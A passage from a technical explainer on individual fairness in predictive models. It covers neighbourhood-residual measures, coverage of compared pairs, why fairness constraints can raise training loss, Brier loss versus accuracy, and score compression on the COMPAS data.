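| Amazon | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Flickr | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Pubmed | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Cora | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Citeseer | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Averaging the score over repetitions, instead of calculating it from average results, could change it slightly, but not from 0.90 to 0.69. With the recalculated scores, using only the known pairs does better than expansion on Coauthor, Amazon and Cora. The ranking also depends on the weights. On Coauthor, expansion scores higher only if F1 has a weight below about 0.6.

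### Comparing each person with a neighbourhood

Penalties on pairs show which links have large gaps, but not directly which people receive unusual scores. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, compare each person's score with an average over similar people:

residual of i = | f(x_i) − Σ P_ij f(x_j) |.

The weights P_ij add up to 1 and are zero for anyone beyond a chosen distance. A large residual means that a person's score differs greatly from the scores of those around them. Zhao and Ng calculate the distances from features, after removing the directions in which the averages of sensitive groups differ. This gives them a distance for every pair without using human judgments. Nearer people are supposed to count for more, but in the main experiments the furthest permitted neighbour still has 97.5 per cent of the maximum weight, so the result is almost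 a plain average.

Each person also counts as their own neighbour. If Ben is Ana's only other neighbour and has nearly full weight, the average of 0.81 and 0.58 is about 0.695. Ana's residual is then 0.115, half the actual gap between them.

If every pair of neighbours satisfies the Lipschitz condition, all the residuals are small. But small residuals don't guarantee that every pair satisfies the condition, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. For example, someone with a score of 0.5 and two equally weighted neighbours at 0 and 1 has a residual of zero. In *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026) use a similar average because it is simple, but acknowledge earlier criticism that averaging can hide unfair treatment of individuals.

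Cancellation seems to matter in practice. Zhao and Ng trained models with a penalty on squared residuals, then measured the gaps between neighbours directly. On the Adult income data, the strongest penalty cut the average residual by 81 per cent, from 0.075 to 0.014, but cut the average gap between neighbours by only 25 per cent. This can happen when scores rise steadily across the data, because each person then has some neighbours with higher scores and others with lower ones, and the differences cancel. On COMPAS, the average gap fell by 68 per cent.

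The loss of accuracy varied widely. On Adult, Zhao and Ng compared methods at settings where about 18 per cent of people had residuals above 0.005. Accuracy, averaged over the two income brackets, was nearly the same with the neighbourhood penalty (73.67 per cent) as with a penalty on pairs (73.45 per cent). On COMPAS, they used AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a random defendant who reoffended than to a random one who did not. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5. The model's AUC fell from 0.674 without a penalty to 0.661 with a moderate one and 0.618 with the strongest.

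For predicting salaries, a light neighbourhood penalty slightly reduced the typical error, from 5,252 to 5,097, and narrowed the average gap by 11 per cent. The lightest pairwise penalty tested raised the error to 10,749 but narrowed the gap by 60 per cent, so the two results are not directly comparable. Results on the small data sets were mixed. Over five repetitions with a strong penalty, the model's success rate at predicting which of two heart-attack patients would die first fell from 67 to 54 per cent. For predicting which of two people released from prison would be rearrested first, a similar penalty raised the success rate from 56 to 64 per cent.

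### Isolated people and coverage

A person with no neighbours is compared only with themselves, so their residual is zero whatever score they receive. In the earlier four-person example, applicant D has no links and would look perfectly fairly treated both before and after the repair that widened the gap between D and C. Zhao and Ng state that a zero of this kind is not evidence of fairness. They therefore report coverage, the share of people with at least one neighbour other than themselves, and calculate violation rates separately for the people covered.

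Coverage was above 98 per cent on Adult and COMPAS, but only 73 to 75 per cent on the heart-attack data. At 75 per cent coverage, a violation rate of 30 per cent over all patients would mean a rate of 40 per cent among those who could be compared with anyone. The lower rate is calculated as if the unchecked quarter of patients had all been treated fairly.

Links cover a much smaller share of people when they come from judgments instead of a formula. The pairs that the students in Jung and colleagues' study wanted treated equally cover at most 49 per cent of the defendants. The 50 known pairs on Coauthor cover at most 0.5 per cent of the nodes. If Zhao and Ng's measure used only those 50 pairs, at least 99.5 per cent of the residuals would be zero before anyone trained a fairer model.

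A bank can raise coverage by accepting more distant people as neighbours, but this makes the comparisons less meaningful. Zhao and Ng widened the permitted distance in the heart-attack data until it linked 25 per cent of training pairs instead of 5 per cent. The share of isolated patients fell from 10 to 3 per cent, but the model's success rate at predicting who would die first fell from 72 to 68 per cent. They suggest that in such a small data set, wide neighbourhoods may smooth together the risks of patients who are not comparable.

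## What accuracy is given up, and how it is measured

Wider neighbourhoods worsened both Zhao and Ng's heart-attack predictions and their salary predictions. For salaries, linking 25 per cent of pairs instead of 5 per cent raised the typical error from about 5,370 to 6,670, although everybody in the training data already had a neighbour at 5 per cent. Some of the accuracy lost by adding comparisons follows from logic alone.

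### Why extra constraints cannot lower the best training loss

Let F(K) be the set of available predictors that respect the permitted gap for every pair in a list K. If the bank adds pairs to make a longer list K′, any predictor that respects K′ also respects K, so F(K′) lies inside F(K). The best predictor in F(K′) was therefore already available before the bank added the pairs, and

lowest loss over F(K) ≤ lowest loss over F(K′).

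Tightening a tolerance has the same effect, because it also removes predictors and never adds any. If the judges' permitted gaps are no tighter than the true distances, the lowest training losses come in a fixed order:

no constraints ≤ known pairs ≤ all pairs ≤ best constant score.

A small measured loss of accuracy may therefore mean only that the bank has imposed few constraints. In the four-person example, adding one more similarity judgment raised the necessary movement from 0.15 to 0.225.

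The argument applies to the exact minimum when the training data and loss function stay the same and every pair has its own limit. A limit on the average excess can become easier to meet as the list of pairs grows, as in Jung and colleagues' tennis example. Training may also stop before reaching the minimum, so the measured loss sometimes falls when a constraint is added.

### What the known pairs reveal about the cost

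Suppose a pool has 100 matched pairs of applicants like Ana and Ben. In each pair, the two applicants are at distance 0.05, and one repaid while the other defaulted. People in different pairs are at distance 1, so nothing limits the gap between their scores. As before, the loss is the average difference between a person's score and their outcome, which is 1 for repayment and 0 for default.

| Matched pairs judged | Lowest training loss | Violations among the 100 pairs |
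|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.0475 | 90 |
| 50 | 0.2375 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.475 | 0 |

With ten judgments, the bank measures an accuracy loss of 0.0475. Being fair to everybody would lose ten times as much, and the bank's model still violates the true metric on all 90 unjudged pairs. The bank can calculate only the first figure, because the other two depend on distances it doesn't have. It does know that being fair to everybody would lose at least 0.0475 and at most 0.5, the loss of the best constant score.

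Researchers can measure all three quantities when they start with a complete metric and hide most of it, as in the experiments with *FairExpand*.

### When constraints improve predictions for new people

If each applicant in the matched pairs had a 50 per cent chance of repaying, the unconstrained model fits the training data perfectly by memorizing who happened to repay. This does not help it predict which of next year's applicants will repay.

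To measure the damage, we need a loss that judges probabilities. The Brier loss is the average squared difference between score and outcome. For a person whose true chance of repaying is p and whose score is s, its expected value is

p(1 − p) + (s − p)².

The first term comes from chance, so no score can reduce it. The second is the squared error in the predicted probability. If next year's applicants have the same files, the memorized scores of 1 and 0 have an expected Brier loss of 0.5. Scores of 0.525 and 0.475, which satisfy the fairness condition under the full metric, have an expected loss of about 0.2506. The condition therefore roughly halves the loss on new people, although it made the training loss much worse.

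Repairing a model's scores to meet the fairness constraints can make them more accurate when the true chances already meet those constraints. Suppose Ana's and Ben's true chances are 0.72 and 0.68, the model gives them 0.81 and 0.58, and the permitted gap is 0.05. Lowering Ana's score and raising Ben's by 0.09 each gives 0.72 and 0.67, which meets the limit and brings both scores closer to the true chances. In general, if the true chances satisfy every constraint, the repair with the smallest total of squared changes reduces the expected Brier loss by at least the average squared change. Statisticians call this approach least squares under a convex constraint, and *A new perspective on least squares under convex constraint* (2014) works out the main part of the error that remains.

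Shah's repair has no such guarantee, because it minimizes the largest change to any one score. Suppose 99 applicants score 0.9, one scores 0.1, and all 100 must have equal scores. Shah's repair gives everyone 0.5, while the least-squares repair gives everyone 0.892. If every applicant's true chance is 0.9, Shah's repair raises the average squared error from 0.0064 to 0.16.

*Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along* (2022) shows that enforcing individual fairness can also improve accuracy when a model is applied to a different population, provided that the true relationship between features and outcomes is individually fair.

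If the true chances violate a constraint, more data cannot eliminate the loss of accuracy. Suppose two applicants have true chances of 0.9 and 0.5, but their scores may differ by at most 0.1. The fair scores with the lowest expected Brier loss are 0.75 and 0.65. Each is 0.15 from the true chance, which adds 0.0225 to the expected loss.

Even a wrong constraint may help a bank that has little data. Suppose the bank estimates each person's chance from the records of 25 past applicants, and the true chances are near one half. Giving two people the average of their estimates lowers the expected squared error if their true chances differ by less than about 0.14. With 400 records for each person, averaging helps only if they differ by less than about 0.035.

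These comparisons assume that the recorded outcomes are right. If a lender recorded late payments more strictly for one group, a model that reproduced the bias would look accurate on equally biased test data, and a fairer model would look worse. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025), which is about group fairness, cites studies in which fairness constraints raised accuracy on unbiased data. In other cases the loss of predictive accuracy is real and intended, as when a college departs from predicted grades to make up for past discrimination.

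### Tighter tolerances and compressed scores on COMPAS

Shah trained neural networks to predict reoffending from seven features of COMPAS defendants, with a penalty for large gaps between similar people. The scaled penalty multiplies the tolerance by the distance, so closer pairs need closer scores. The flat penalty applies the same tolerance to every pair at distance 1 or less. Shah also took the network trained with the scaled penalty and a tolerance of 0.10, and compressed its scores towards one half:

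new score = 0.5 + a × (old score − 0.5).

With a = 0.1, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.54 and a score of 0.2 becomes 0.47. The gap between any two people's scores shrinks to a tenth of its size, whether or not the two people are similar.

The table gives averages over five splits of the data. Shah counted violations using the medians from the two panels, 0.039 for African-American defendants and 0.063 for Caucasian defendants, regardless of the tolerance a network was trained with.

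| Method | Accuracy | Similar pairs in violation | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled penalty, tolerance 0.10 | 68.09% | 22.12% | 0.2113 |
| Scaled penalty, panel medians | 67.17% | 3.39% | 0.2183 |
| Scaled penalty, 0.039 for both groups | 66.64% | 1.87% | 0.2220 |
| Flat penalty, tolerance 0.10 | 67.93% | 31.16% | 0.2096 |
| Flat penalty, panel medians | 67.83% | 16.14% | 0.2119 |
| Flat penalty, 0.039 for both groups | 67.55% | 10.36% | 0.2140 |
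| Compression, a = 0.75 | 68.09% | 9.54% | 0.2163 |
| Compression, a = 0.5 | 68.09% | 2.04% | 0.2243 |
| Compression, a = 0.1 | 68.09% | 0% | 0.2439 |

With the scaled penalty, moving from a tolerance of 0.10 to the panel medians removed about 85 per cent of the violations and lowered accuracy by 0.92 percentage points. Compression with a = 0.1 removed every observed violation without changing accuracy. Compression is therefore the best method in the table on these two measures.

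Compressing the scores does not change accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 each score falls, and compression never moves a score across 0.5. But it raises the Brier loss about 84 per cent of the way from the original model's loss to 0.25, the loss from giving everyone a score of 0.5.

The lost information matters to anyone who uses a cut-off other than 0.5. If a default costs a bank four times as much as turning away a good customer, the bank should lend only to people whose chance of repaying is at least 0.8. After compression with a = 0.1, all scores lie between 0.45 and 0.55, so the bank would lend to nobody. Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 weights the two kinds of error equally, while the Brier loss averages the weighted errors over every possible weighting, assuming that the user picks the matching cut-off each time (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025, *A Consequentialist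 Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*).

The Brier loss is also a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is lowest only when the predictions are the true probabilities (*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, 2025). AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is no better than accuracy at detecting compression.

If a were 0.1, a bank that knew this could undo the compression by lending to everyone with a score above 0.53 instead of 0.8. It would then make the same decisions as before, with the same unfairness. Compression changes people's treatment only if the scores are used as probabilities in a lottery, as in Dwork and colleagues' definition. We can calculate the effect in that case from the published Brier losses, which fit the formula 0.25 − 0.0641a + 0.0254a² to within rounding. The share of correct decisions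 in a lottery is 0.5 + 0.0641a, which falls from 56.4 per cent with the original scores to 50.6 per cent with a = 0.1, close to the 50 per cent expected from a coin flip.

By the same formula, stretching the original scores away from 0.5 by about a quarter would lower the Brier loss from 0.2113 to about 0.2096. The starting network's scores were therefore already too close to 0.5, perhaps because Shah had trained it with a fairness penalty. The table includes no network trained without such a penalty, so it shows how much accuracy is lost by tightening a fairness rule, but not by introducing one.

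Shah fitted the distance formulas to features that included sex and charge severity, then replaced those two with COMPAS risk scores for this comparison. The formulas therefore no longer describe what the panels considered similar, and the violations are not violations of people's own judgments. All the evaluated pairs were within one group, so the figures don't measure gaps between African-American and Caucasian defendants.

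Limiting how far each score can move gives a bank a rougher guarantee about predictive loss. Shah proves that if no score moves by more than r, the average Brier loss changes by at most 2r − r², and decisions at a cut-off of 0.5 change only for people whose original scores were within r of the cut-off. For r = 0.05, the Brier loss can rise by up to 0.0975, which is more than twice the difference in Brier loss between the original COMPAS model and a constant score of 0.5.

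### Filling in missing data without losing accuracy

In *Matrix Estimation for Individual Fairness* (2023), Zhang, Cen and Shah (Devavrat Shah, not the Shrey Shah who wrote the COMPAS comparison) prove that under certain conditions a bank can make its model fairer without increasing its prediction error. In their setting, some information about people is missing, such as a test result or a film rating, and the rest contains random errors. They use two people's records to calculate the distance between them, so no similarity judgments are missing.

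Their method cleans the data before an ordinary model uses it. The data form a table with m people as rows and n features as columns, with values between −1 and 1:

1. Put a zero in every missing cell.
2. Write the table as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength. This is the singular value decomposition.
3. Discard every pattern whose strength is below a threshold, since weak patterns are mostly noise.
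4. Add up the remaining patterns, scale the result to make up for the missing cells, and cut off any values outside the range from −1 to 1.

The model must already satisfy a Lipschitz condition on the data it receives. Zhang and colleagues prove that the cleaning step then multiplies the permitted ratio of outcome gap to distance in the observed data by a factor K₂. If no pattern is concentrated in a few cells, K₂ is at most of the order

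√(r × m / (n × q)),

where r is the number of patterns kept and q is the share of cells observed. Fairness improves if K₂ is below 1, which the bound ensures once n is much larger than rm/q.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a guarantee about people's true records. If cleaning leaves each person's record within e of the truth, the distance between two cleaned records exceeds the true distance by at most 2e. Two people who are truly similar therefore get similar outcomes, though the difference allowed between them grows by an amount proportional to e. When cells are missing independently and at random, a standard choice of threshold makes the average error of the cleaned table shrink towards zero as the table grows. They conclude that with enough features per person, the same threshold gives both fairness and good predictions.

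This is consistent with the argument about shrinking sets of predictors. Cleaning helps a model that would otherwise respond to noise, as a correct constraint would, and the accuracy guarantee applies to very large tables.

The condition on n rules out most lending and criminal justice data. Even with one pattern and no missing cells, it would require far more than 5,829 features for each of the 5,829 COMPAS defendants, and Shah's networks used seven. Zhang and colleagues warn that when there are too few features, cleaning tends to make everyone's records alike, which does not necessarily improve individual fairness. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 also makes people more alike, but like any cut-off, it can give nearly identical people opposite scores.

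The test of the method used artificial data with 200 people in ten clusters and 800 features, and a neural network to predict the true values. The fairness measure is the average ratio of the gap between two people's outcomes to the distance between them, so lower is better.

| Share of cells observed | Prediction error, without / with cleaning | Ratio on observed data, without / with | Ratio on true data, without / with |
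|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.33 / 0.34 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.45 / 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.18 / 0.02 | 0.63 / 0.65 |
| 20% | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 0.03 | 0.81 / 0.82 |
| 40% | 0.07 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.84 / 0.84 |

Cleaning made the predictions much fairer on the observed data and raised the error by at most 0.01. But it made the predictions slightly less fair, or left them unchanged, when fairness was measured against people's true features. The fairness gain in the first row is the largest but also the least impressive, because a model that has learned little gives similar outputs to everyone. Neither model in that row had learned much, since guessing zero for every value would give an error of about a third.

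The measured K₂ rose from 0.06 with 5 per cent of cells observed to 0.49 with 40 per cent, whereas the bound falls as q rises if r stays the same. This is probably because more patterns pass the threshold when there are more data. The bound is pessimistic here, since all the values were below 1 with only 800 features, while the formula requires well over 5,000 for ten patterns with 40 per cent of cells observed. In a second experiment, on film ratings by 6,040 users, cleaning again reduced the ratio on observed data. Zhang and colleagues could not test accuracy against the users' true preferences because these are unknown.

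### Reporting the trade-off

An evaluation should report a proper loss, such as the Brier loss, alongside accuracy. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that proper losses were rare, while accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three. If a bank knows that its cut-off will lie between, say, 0.7 and 0.9, it can use their version of the Brier loss, which averages only over cut-offs in that range.

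The choice of accuracy measure can decide which models look worth using. On a mortality data set, Zhao and Ng tested 11 strengths of their fairness penalty and looked for settings that no other setting beat on both fairness and prediction. Six qualified when they measured prediction by how well the model ranked people by risk, but only one did when they used a Brier loss averaged over time.

Violations should be counted on judged pairs that the learner has never seen. A bank could set aside a random fifth of its panel's judgments, train on the rest, and count violations among those it set aside. It should exclude pairs whose limit already follows from a chain of training pairs, since a model that meets the limits along the chain will pass automatically. It should also publish the number of pairs tested. If none of 300 independent pairs is violated, the true rate could still be as high as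 about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Shah doesn't report how many similar pairs were checked, so we can't calculate this upper bound for the compressed scores.

Models need to be compared on the same pairs with the same tolerance. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (Ding, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem with deriving the tolerance from distances inside each model. A model that spreads people further apart internally gets a looser tolerance, so it looks fairer without treating anyone more alike. The paper therefore sets the tolerance once, using reference data, and reports both the share of pairs in violation and the average excess. The two measures can rank models differently. If one model exceeds the limit by 0.01 on 10% of pairs and another by 0.5 on 1% of pairs, the second has fewer violations but five times the average excess across all pairs.

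Reducing the largest residuals may lower accuracy more than reducing the average residual. On the salary data, Zhao and Ng compared a penalty on the average residual with one aimed at the largest residuals, at the same strength. The share of people with large residuals fell from 7.6 to 1.3 per cent, but the average prediction error rose from about 8,240 to 10,940.

Coverage is the share of the population that the violation rate describes. A test on 300 pairs involves at most 600 people, or about a tenth of the COMPAS defendants. Evaluators should also state the comparison group, because Zhao and Ng's residuals can change when that group changes, even if a person's own score stays the same.

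A fairness method should be compared with simply compressing the scores, which uses no information about who is similar. *FairExpand* has no such baseline, but the straight lines in Jung and colleagues' error curves provide one, because replacing predictions with coin flips compresses the scores.

For a fair comparison, the evaluator compresses the original scores until they cause as many violations as the method under test, then compares the proper losses. Shah's table allows two approximate comparisons. The strictest scaled penalty and compression with a = 0.5 both leave about 2 per cent of pairs in violation, with Brier losses of 0.2220 and 0.2243. The strictest flat penalty and compression with a = 0.75 both leave about 10 per cent, with losses of 0.2140 and 0.2163. In both cases, training with similarity information gave a loss 0.0023 lower than compression did. Comparing accuracy instead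 would have hidden this small gain, because compression had the higher accuracy both times.
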